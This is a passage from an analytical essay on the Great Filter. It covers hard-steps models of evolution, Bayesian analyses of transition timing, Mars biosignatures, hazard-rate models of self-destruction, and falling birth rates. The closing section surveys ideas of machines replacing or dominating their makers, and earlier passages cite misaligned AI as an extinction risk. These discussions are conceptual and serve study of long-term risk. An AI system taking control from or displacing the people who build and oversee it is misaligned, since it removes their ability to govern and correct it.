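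Hanson applied this to the fossil record as known in the 1990s. He found roughly similar gaps, of between half a billion and two billion years, between the Earth's cooling, the first cells, large complex cells, a speeding up of evolution that may mark the origin of sex, multicellular life and the present. After allowing for changes in the environment, he settled on seven to nine hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each. On the lock model, the time left over should also be about 0.3 billion years. The later estimate of a billion years fits a smaller number of steps better, but it doesn't refute him, because these durations vary widely around their average.

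We also can't tell from the fossil record how large the early filter is. Suppose a planet must complete four hard steps within a habitable period of five billion years. If each step has an expected time of 50 billion years, about one suitable planet in 240,000 completes them all. If each has an expected time of 700 trillion years, about one in $10^{22}$ does, which is rare enough to explain why we see no other civilizations, even if no danger lies ahead. The planets that succeeded would have much the same history in both cases.

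### How much the dates can tell us

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that each transition has a constant chance per year once the previous one is complete. To assume little about the rates, they spread the expected time for each transition evenly over orders of magnitude, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to $10^{19}$ years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all the steps finished in time.

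The table gives their results for all four transitions, with life appearing 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion and sex 1.2 billion.

| Chance that intelligence evolves while the planet is habitable | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in $10^{12}$ | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in $10^{24}$ | 71% | 11% |

The dates are strong evidence against fast rates. If complex cells typically evolved within ten million years of becoming possible, a wait of two billion years would be extremely surprising. But once the expected times are much longer than the Earth's habitable life, lengthening them further barely changes how well they fit the dates, for the same reason that the 10-hour and 100-hour locks look alike. The probabilities assigned to one in $10^{12}$ and one in $10^{24}$ therefore depend mostly on the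 longest wait the model allowed at the outset.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering the upper limit. They had to cap each expected time at about 16 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of arising. They think such a cap is unreasonable, because some transitions may have required many components to come together by luck. For instance, a chain of 300 amino acids has more than $10^{285}$ possible shapes. Modern proteins fold into the right one in seconds because evolution has selected chains that fold reliably, but there was no such selection before life began. This is a good reason to allow for enormous waiting times, though it doesn't show that any actual transition needed one.

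Their model also bears on the common argument that life must arise easily because it appeared early. Wilman and colleagues take the early appearance as a sign that the origin of life may not be the filter, and name complex cells as the most popular candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that an early start rules out an extremely improbable origin only if life arose within a few million years of the Earth becoming habitable, or a few tens of millions at most. The rocks cannot show that life arose this quickly, because the oldest proposed traces of life are up to several hundred million years younger than the oceans. When the model allowed for an almost instant origin, the result was compatible with simple life being common, but intelligent life was still rare.

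The calculation also assumes that our existence is no evidence of how common intelligence is. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, weights hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict. Under that rule, the same model favours fast rates.

### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, question whether the steps were improbable. They consider the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They grant that these look like hard steps, since each seems to have happened once and the gaps between them differ by no more than a factor of about three. They claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

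They first argue that a step may appear to have happened only once because other occurrences left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their light-harvesting organelles by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If the *Paulinella* line had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised it as a second case.

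Alternatively, the first success may have prevented a second. Established organisms can occupy the available niche, or change the planet so that the step can't happen again. Early photosynthetic life, for example, filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. So a step that happened once in the record may still have been likely.

The second part concerns timing, and the best evidence is the history of atmospheric oxygen. The atmosphere held only a trace of oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The Earth has therefore been fit for people for only the last 9 per cent or so of its history. On this view, humans appeared late because they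 could not have lived here much earlier.

Oxygen explains some of the dates better than others. There was too little of it for humans until about 400 million years ago, and probably too little for complex cells until about 2.2 billion years ago, but biologists still dispute whether a lack of oxygen delayed animals. Oxygen cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began, because both came before there was oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues suggest other triggers for those, such as the end of heavy meteorite bombardment or the cooling of the oceans, but there is less agreement about them. Mills and colleagues also accept that a suitable environment explains why an innovation did not happen sooner, but not how it happened.

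Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of this idea. They assumed that vertebrates could reach land only after oxygen rose, which they dated to 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could evolve only after that. The shorter waits made fast rates more credible, but over 60 per cent of the probability still went to a chance below one in $10^{12}$. This reply is weaker than it looks because the prior still allowed waits of up to $10^{19}$ years, which dates alone cannot exclude.

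A better objection is that the environmental account moves Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. Oxygen took about four billion years to build up on Earth, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable when it is about five and a half billion years old, with no obvious connection between the two timescales. Mills and colleagues answer that, in models of the Earth's chemistry, oxygen eventually rises once photosynthesis exists, and that this might happen faster on other planets. They do not know whether the Earth's pace is typical. If most planets are too slow, there is still an early filter, but it is geological.

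The steps behind us could account for the whole filter, but the Earth's history doesn't show that they do. Observations of other planets could provide better evidence. If the origin of life is hard, Mills and colleagues expect telescopes to find few Earth-like planets with gases produced by life. If only oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth and few should have oxygen-rich air. If no step is hard, all stages should be common, with older planets further along.

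Red dwarfs can burn for a trillion years. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, if there are several hard steps, such long habitable periods would favour planets around these stars by four to ten orders of magnitude. Since we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that red dwarfs will turn out to be very poor places for complex life.

### Why life on Mars could be bad news

We can learn far more about how improbable a step is from a second independent example than from another date for the first. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times on Earth, so its simpler forms can't be extraordinarily improbable. Mars could supply a second example of the origin of life, and it would be free of the selection effect, because our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth but not on Mars.

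Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars is sterile. If life arose independently on two planets around the same star, it has presumably arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so the filter must come after the origin of life and possibly lies ahead of us. Finding more complex life would be worse news because it would rule out more of the early steps. Microbes would still leave most of our evolutionary past as a possible location for the filter, but a fossil of something like a vertebrate would rule out nearly all of it.

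How bad the news would be depends on what one believed before. Suppose a single barrier accounts for the whole filter, and someone gives a 60 per cent probability to the origin of life, 30 per cent to a later biological step and 10 per cent to something in our future. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would rule out the first and raise the others to 75 and 25 per cent. For someone who thought each of Hanson's eleven steps equally likely to be the barrier, the probability that it lies ahead would rise only from 9 to 10 per cent. If fossils of complex animals ruled out all but three of the eleven, it would rise to 33 per cent. Martian microbes should therefore be most worrying to people whose optimism rests on the origin of life being a fluke.

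The argument also requires the two origins to be independent. Meteorites can carry material between Earth and Mars, and Hanson observes that if life began on one and spread to the other, we would know little more than before. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict from their model that any life on Mars appeared very early and shares an ancestor with life on Earth. Even two separate origins might mislead us if the young Earth and the young Mars shared some condition that most planets lack.

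A sterile Mars would be slightly encouraging. If life arose on half of all planets like early Mars, we would still expect half of them to be lifeless, so finding no life on Mars would only halve the odds of that hypothesis relative to one on which life is extremely rare.

### What Perseverance found

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a core from a mudstone called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient riverbed in Jezero Crater on Mars. In September 2025 the agency announced that the rock contained a potential biosignature, meaning a feature that may have a biological origin but needs more study. The rock has ring-shaped marks resembling leopard spots, and the rover detected two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite, that microbes sometimes help to form on Earth. El Cronista's *La NASA detectó indicios de vida* quotes NASA's Katie Stack Morgan as saying that the findings make non-biological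 explanations less likely, but that the team cannot rule them out.

A follow-up study in 2026 identified the organic material in Cheyava Falls and a second rock nearby as macromolecular carbon, which SciTechDaily's *Perseverance Finds Organic Carbon Preserved Just Beneath the Martian Surface* describes as large, tangled networks of carbon atoms. Both living and non-living processes can produce it, and it also occurs in meteorites. Kyle Uckert, one of the study's leaders, says in Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that the result does not favour either origin and that laboratories on Earth need to examine the samples.

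An earlier claim of Martian life gives reason for caution. In 1998, Hanson cited a recent claim of fossil microbes in the Martian meteorite ALH84001 as possible evidence that the first steps are easy. Later analyses found that ordinary geology could produce similar features, according to ITHome's *NASA 毅力号发现潜在生物特征样本，然而火星样本返回计划早已取消*, which is based on a CNN report.

The core is still on Mars. NASA moved to end its sample-return programme after cost estimates reached 11 billion dollars and the expected return slipped to 2040, and Congress agreed. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) and *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, 2026) report that in November 2026 the agency began looking for new ways to fetch the samples. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and return Martian material around 2031.

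Even proof that microbes made the spots would not show that Martian life began independently of life on Earth, as Bostrom's argument requires. The mudstone formed perhaps 3.2 to 3.8 billion years ago, when Earth probably already had life, so meteorites could have carried organisms from one planet to the other. To show a separate origin, researchers would need evidence that Martian life had a different chemistry from ours, and rock that old may not preserve it.

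## How likely is a technological species to destroy itself?

Neither the silent sky nor the fossil record tells us how much of the filter lies ahead. A more direct approach is to ask how the risk of self-destruction builds up over time. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a civilisation ends, given that it has lasted until then. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of surviving to time $T$ is

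$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the integral of the risk over all future time the cumulative risk, $X$. The chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$, which is above zero only if $X$ is finite. Even a small risk is therefore eventually fatal if it never falls, but a species may survive a much larger risk that falls quickly enough.

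Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year. If it never changes, the integral reaches 10 after 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005 per cent. If the hazard instead halves smoothly every century, the integral never exceeds $0.001 \times 100/\ln 2$, or about 0.144, and 87 per cent of civilisations survive indefinitely. The table compares these two cases with three others that start from the same rate.

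| Path of the hazard rate | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 1 million years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Halves every century towards a floor of one in a million a year | 87% | 86% | 32% | 0% |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0% |
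| Rises by 0.1 percentage points every century | 0.2% | practically 0% | practically 0% | 0% |

In the fourth row, the hazard falls forever, but too slowly for its integral to be finite. The last row uses an assumption from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth in consumption therefore adds the same amount to the hazard every year.

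To pass the Great Filter, a civilisation only has to survive until it has spread so widely that no single catastrophe can end it. If the hazard halves every century, the chance of success is almost the same whether spreading that far takes 1,000 years or 10,000. If the hazard is constant, success is about 8,000 times less likely when it takes 10,000 years. The main dispute is therefore about whether the hazard falls, and how soon.

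### Natural and human-made risk

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to put an upper bound on its natural extinction rate. Under the survival formula, the species would have had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long at a rate of one in 130,000 a year, and about one chance in a million at one in 22,000 a year. The true rate is therefore probably lower than either, although survival may bias this evidence, since only a species that survived can look back on such a record.

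No comparable record exists for human-made risk. The best-known figures are personal estimates, and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) collects several of them. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total risk this century at one in six, so on his view nearly all of the danger comes from human activity. As steady annual rates, these are about 0.0001 per cent and 0.18 per cent. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by then, though it might recover from a collapse.

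If Ord's rate lasted for 10,000 years, about one civilisation in 80 million would survive. But part of his one-in-six estimate isn't self-destruction as defined here. It covers existential catastrophes, which include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and he attributes much of the risk to misaligned AI, which might survive the extinction it caused.

Humanity's survival so far barely tests these estimates. It has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. Its chance of surviving that long would have been 86 per cent at an annual risk of 0.18 per cent, 44 per cent at 1 per cent, and less than 2 per cent at 5 per cent. Survival since 1945 is therefore evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.2 per cent from one a hundredth as large.

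### Why the hazard might stay high

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, and some of the millions of people able to use it would have destroyed cities.

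His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

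- It makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, as in the case of the battery and glass.
- It gives powerful states a strong reason to use destructive force. If each side in the Cold War could have wiped out the other's missiles by striking first, fear alone might have started a war.
- It rewards a great many people for doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as with a much worse version of global warming.
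- It carries a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people decide to use it and are wrong about the risk.

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how such a mistake could happen. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

A black ball could keep the hazard high through what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, the danger from having a technology, or transition risk, the danger from developing a new one. If no defence exists against a known weapon, the state risk never ends. Even if every known weapon has a defence, each new draw from the urn carries a transition risk. If each century's inventions had a 1 per cent chance of including a fatal one, 37 per cent of civilisations would survive 100 centuries.

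The hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests, because Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A world could be vulnerable in this sense without facing any risk of extinction. He also describes a stronger version about existential catastrophe. He treats even the weaker version as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. As far as he knows, no human civilisation has destroyed itself with its own inventions, and he attributes this to luck.

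In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson objects that he has not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or similar means. This counts against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, because a single discovery could create the danger without any earlier trend.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns the first kind of vulnerability into numbers. Let $E$ be the number of actors who could end civilisation and $P$ the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives $y$ years is

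$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

and the median lifetime is about $0.7/(EP)$. With a million actors and a chance of one in a billion each, the combined hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the same as in the first row of the table, and the median lifetime is about 690 years. Each actor in this example is extremely unlikely to do harm. The danger comes from their number.

To estimate roughly how large $E$ might become, Sotos counted the author names on papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.6 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These are counts of people with relevant skills, none of whom is known to have a way to end civilisation. Sotos gives no comparable evidence for $P$. He regards one in a billion as optimistic, but if $P$ were one in a trillion, the median lifetime would be about 690,000 years.

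He expects every technological species to face this danger. Evolution needs a way to pass on instructions, and no such process is perfect, so any evolved species will have something like genetic disease. That gives it a strong motive to learn how to edit its own biology. A species can use the same knowledge to cause disease, and he thinks it will probably acquire that knowledge before it settles other planets.

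The obvious objection is that defences will improve. Sotos accounts for defence in his model by defining $E$ as the number of actors whose attack would succeed, but he doubts that $E$ stays at zero. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. A cure also has to reach billions of people before the disease does, and somebody has to decide in time to use it. He admits that these points are speculative. They make it credible that defence could fail for a long time, but a constant hazard also requires that tens of thousands of years of further science give defenders no lasting advantage, even though one general defence, such as buildings that filter every germ from the air, could stop many different attacks.

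### Why the hazard might fall

Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations go through a "time of perils" soon after they acquire dangerous technology, and that the ones that learn to limit its use survive. Under this hypothesis, the hazard is high for a few centuries and then becomes very low.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons why this might happen. First, new technology can protect people, as vaccines do, as well as endanger them. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, a civilisation that stops developing at a dangerous level faces a constant hazard and eventually dies. One that moves on spends less time in danger. If the dangerous stage has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and a civilisation takes 200 years to cross it, its chance of dying there is 18 per cent. Crossing it in 100 years cuts that to about 10 per cent.

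The second reason is that a richer society should be willing to pay more for safety. Aschenbrenner's original paper, from 2020, modelled the hazard as

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\, C_t^{\varepsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

where $C_t$ is consumption, $H_t$ is the output of safety goods, and $\bar{\delta}$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants. As people grow richer, each further increase in consumption matters less to them, while they have more to lose if civilisation ends. The best policy therefore moves more and more labour and research from consumption to safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, and economists call such a path a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some of them see in pollution. But if consumption adds to the risk much faster than safety goods reduce it, and safety research brings rapidly diminishing returns, Aschenbrenner finds that a catastrophe may be impossible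 to avoid.

Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but is not convinced. The largest risks in most estimates, from engineered diseases and AI, grow with technology rather than with consumption, and safety research can create new dangers. A method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could also direct them towards it. He also doubts that governments will choose anything close to the best policy, because safety from extinction benefits every country and so each has a reason to let others pay for it.

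The later versions of the model largely avoid the first objection, because the hazard in them depends directly on technology and on the share of possible consumption that society gives up for safety. The objection about policy is harder to answer, and an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows why it matters. The hazard in this example is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 per cent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, policy improves too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

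Their 2024 version concludes that faster development typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or if development is itself dangerous. The December 2025 version adds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't show how often real governments, let alone unknown species, fail badly enough for faster development to raise the risk.

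Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk enough. International unity, for example, would lead decision-makers to count harm to the whole world rather than to one country. For a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, this change would make prevention at most 20 times as important, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that. He concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, though he leaves aside the possibility of AI ending the perils by putting civilisation under the control of one careful agent.

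Thorstad criticises combining a high estimate of today's risk with the belief that it will soon become very low. Someone who thinks today's risk is small can agree with him and still expect humanity to last. His argument does show how much a civilisation's chance of survival depends on the length of the dangerous period. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, 64 per cent of civilisations survive two centuries, 11 per cent survive ten, and about one in 70,000 survives fifty.

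### Would it stop nearly every civilisation?

*Avoiding the "Great Filter"* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) lists nuclear war, pandemics, AI, asteroid impacts and climate change as possible late filters. By Bostrom's test, none of these explains why we see no signs of other civilisations unless it stops virtually every advanced one.

Sotos claims his model does this. With a median lifetime of about 700 years, only one civilisation in $10^{24}$ would still be communicating after 56,000 years. The calculation is correct, because the number of survivors halves every 700 years and 80 halvings reduce it by a factor of about $10^{24}$. But it assumes that no civilisation escapes the danger by expanding within those 56,000 years. After 1,000 years, 37 per cent would still be alive, and the share would take about 13,800 years to fall to one in a million.

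Settling other planets could let a civilisation survive even if no planet ever became safe. Suppose a settled planet loses its civilisation after 1,000 years on average, but founds a new settlement every 500 years on average. If disasters strike the planets independently, the chance that the whole family of settlements dies out is the rate of loss divided by the rate of founding, or one half. Thorstad objects that settling space protects mainly against natural disasters and would do little about engineered diseases or misaligned AI. If he is right that such disasters could reach many planets at once, the calculation is too optimistic. But a filter has to stop almost all civilisations, so it would fail if even a small share of them had well-separated settlements.

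The model also assumes that every civilisation has the same hazard. Sotos notes that uneven risk among the actors within a civilisation makes survival less likely, since a single actor who is certain to strike ends the civilisation at once. But differences between civilisations raise the share that survives. Suppose 99 per cent of civilisations have a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and the other 1 per cent have a hazard of one in a million. After 56,000 years the first group has vanished, but nearly all of the second is still there. About one civilisation in 106 has survived, instead of one in $10^{24}$.

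There are good reasons to expect such differences. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that whether an easy route to disaster exists depends on local facts as well as the laws of physics. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry to start one, it could spread across the whole planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The same knowledge would not create that danger on Earth. Similarly, a disease is dangerous only to bodies that cannot resist it.

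Politics and psychology probably vary between species too. Bostrom's hypothesis applies only to worlds in the semi-anarchic default condition, and he lists effective policing and global government among the possible ways to leave it. A species that already had a single government when it learned biotechnology, or whose members never wanted to kill one another, might face little danger from it. The best candidate for a universal trap is therefore a hidden danger in physics, such as an experiment that every curious species performs and that destroys the planet. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and good intentions and good government would not protect a species from a danger that nobody suspects. Nobody has found such an experiment, and analyses of the proposed examples have found the chance of disaster to be negligible.

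### Collapse and extinction

A civilisation can also collapse and recover, and the historical evidence is almost entirely about collapse. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) say that many past civilisations fell and that most of them, including the Roman Empire and the Maya, never recovered, while China, Egypt, Greece and Iran later revived.

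Whether these societies recovered depends on what counts as recovery. The Roman state disappeared, but people in its former lands went on farming, writing and working metal. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages. None of these collapses stopped humanity from later building rockets and radio telescopes. We therefore know of many states that failed, but no technological species that died out.

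These cases are also an imperfect guide to a global collapse. When one society collapsed in the past, others kept its knowledge or later reoccupied its land. Rahvar and Rouhani suggest that societies across the whole planet could now collapse together because they are so closely connected. The closest historical parallels to destruction by technology may be cases where the technology came from outside. Bostrom mentions the effect of European ships and weapons on the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and the disappearance of the Neanderthals, which *Homo sapiens*' better tools probably hastened.

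A technological species might recover from even an enormous loss of life. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad recalls Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody. If the first happened today, more than 80 million people would survive, and they could probably rebuild.

The filter is much weaker if species can recover from collapse. Suppose a species needs 10,000 uninterrupted years before it can start to expand, faces a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year, and takes 1,000 years to recover each time. Only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds, but because the species can keep trying, it succeeds after about 44 million years on average, a short time in the life of a planet. If each collapse also had a 1 per cent chance of being permanent, about one species in 220 would still succeed. Those odds are poor for any one species, but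 not nearly low enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

In Sotos's model, a civilisation's lifetime ends when it can no longer communicate with other stars, and he says that an attack on vital infrastructure might be enough to silence it. A species with a lifetime of 700 years in this sense could therefore go silent repeatedly and still eventually expand.

### A limit of 5,000 years

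Rahvar and Rouhani work in the other direction, from the silence to a limit on how long civilisations last. They simplify the Drake equation to

$$N = N_{EH} \cdot f \cdot \frac{L}{L_s}$$

where $N_{EH}$ is the number of habitable Earth-like planets in the galaxy, $f$ the fraction that produce a technological species, $L$ the lifetime of such a species and $L_s$ the time for which a planet can support life. They take a million planets, set $f$ to 1 and use five billion years for $L_s$. If the galaxy contains no more than one civilisation at a time, namely ours, $L$ can be at most about 5,000 years.

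They stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction of how long civilisations live. It changes in proportion to each assumption. They consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, and that range alone moves the limit from 50,000 years down to 500. The value of $f$ matters more. If one habitable planet in a thousand produces a technological species, the limit rises to five million years, and if one in a million does, it is as long as the planet's habitable life. The early steps may be far less likely than that, so the silence may place no useful limit on $L$.

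Even with $f$ set to 1, the 5,000-year limit assumes that silence proves nobody else is there. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that two civilisations in the same galaxy would need to last about 200,000 years to find each other by travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, or about 100,000 years to make contact by radio. They accept that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could overlap without noticing each other. By their reasoning, silence is strong evidence only against lifetimes well above 100,000 years.

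They also argue that we should now be receiving signals from any civilisation that broadcast within the past 100,000 years. This overstates what we can detect, because we observe each star only as it was when its light left. If a civilisation 20,000 light years away broadcast from 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, its signals passed the Earth between 30,000 and 20,000 years ago, before anyone here could detect them.

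### Dying out through low birth rates

A species could also end itself without a catastrophe. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that advanced species stop having enough children to replace themselves. Global fertility fell from a peak of 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to remain stable. Dougan extends the trend and expects fertility to settle at about 1.35 in the 2200s.

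Each generation would then be about 64 per cent as large as the one before, and the population would shrink tenfold roughly every 150 years. In his projection, it peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls below 10,000 soon after the year 3000. If fertility instead settled at 0.6, which he gives as South Korea's present rate, the population would fall below 10,000 by 2434. Some of his figures conflict. He puts the population at about ten million in 2500 in the text, but in 2549 in a table. The arithmetic of decline is still sound, because any fertility rate that stays below replacement for ever leads to extinction.

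The weak point is the assumption that fertility stays that low in every group for centuries. Suppose that 1 per cent of ten billion people belong to communities that average three children, and that their descendants do the same. By the same arithmetic, those 100 million people would become about 3.5 billion in ten generations, or roughly 300 years, while everyone else dwindled. Dougan answers that no advanced economy has reversed a fall in fertility. But national averages can hide small groups with higher fertility, and over many generations those groups determine the size of the total population.

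Dougan suggests that other species would follow the same course, because they too would have few natural enemies, low infant mortality, contraception and attractive alternatives to raising children. To act as a filter, this decline would again have to affect almost every species and every group within it. A species whose members had a strong direct desire for offspring, rather than mainly for sex, might never decline. Dougan also assumes that machines would remain tools and stop working once their makers were gone. If they could keep themselves running, the civilisation would outlast its biological population.

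## Are biological species usually replaced by machines they build?

In Dougan's scenario, machines stop working once the last of their makers has died, but most writers on succession expect machines to take over running a civilisation while its founders are still alive. Succession would be the usual outcome if it happened to just over half of all technological species, which is an easier standard than a late filter has to meet.

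### From Butler to Moravec

The idea that machines might replace the species that builds them dates back to at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed *Darwin among the Machines*. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that more people every day were spending their lives looking after them. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick quotes Butler's line that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them" in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). In Butler's account, people kept improving machines because they were useful, and the machines had no plan to take over.

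Butler's machines could neither think nor build other machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. A year later Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued, in a book on extraterrestrial intelligence, that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it. They thought a society could prevent this only by keeping the machines much less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories.

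The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would be as complex as people within a century, and that humanity would then give way to its "own artificial progeny". He compared this to a "genetic takeover", a speculative account of the origin of life in which RNA or DNA displaced a more primitive system, such as clay crystals. This would be a close precedent for a system being replaced by its own product, but nobody has shown that clay organisms ever existed.

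### The Intelligence Principle

Dick turned these predictions about Earth into a claim about the universe. He calls a universe postbiological if most of the intelligence in it has moved beyond flesh and blood, and he argues that ours may be like this, from three premises:

1. The oldest civilisations could be billions of years old. In our own galaxy, intelligence could have evolved four or five billion years ago.
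2. A technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. Over long periods cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution, and would produce something far beyond biological intelligence.

Dick's third premise rests on what he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures change mainly because people try to preserve and extend their knowledge and intelligence, and that a society will eventually make any improvement in intelligence it can, since it otherwise risks losing to a society that does. Dick thinks biotechnology and genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but that the structure of the human brain limits them, so AI should eventually dominate. He expects a civilisation to remain biological for about its first 100 years in the computer age, to become a mixture of people and machines over the next 900, and to be almost certainly postbiological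 after that.

He acknowledges that little supports this timetable. Social scientists have no accepted theory of how culture evolves, so he extrapolates from present trends. He also accepts that Moravec and others may underestimate moral resistance, though he expects it to weaken over centuries.

A larger difficulty is that the principle does not imply that machines will replace their makers. A society could keep improving the intelligence available to it and still control the machines that supply it. The advantages of intelligence also don't guarantee unlimited improvement, because intelligence has drawbacks. Dick notes that the human brain has hardly changed in 100,000 years, although he also credits intelligence with our species' success over other hominids. Brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, so a still larger brain may not have been worth having. Machines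 avoid those particular problems, but a society might consider the loss of control a drawback too.

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He describes an expected path for AI on Earth, from today's systems to ones that improve themselves, then to a superintelligence that becomes the world's highest decision-maker, and eventually to a machine civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. He then applies the Copernican principle, that the Earth is not special, and infers that any advanced civilisation we might meet is probably a machine. But the principle is normally used to generalise from observations, and Naudé uses it to generalise from a forecast, so his conclusion about other species is no more certain than his forecast about ours.

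### Why most civilisations could be machines when most species are not replaced

The astronomer Seth Shostak argues that if astronomers ever detect a signal, it is much more likely to come from machines than from the species that built them. He reasons that a species becomes detectable when it invents radio and, if humanity is any guide, builds thinking machines within a few hundred years. Those machines could then last for millions of years.

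This claim is about which civilisations exist at a given moment, not what happens to most species. Similarly, long-stay patients may fill most of a hospital's beds on any given day, even if nearly everyone who is admitted goes home the next morning.

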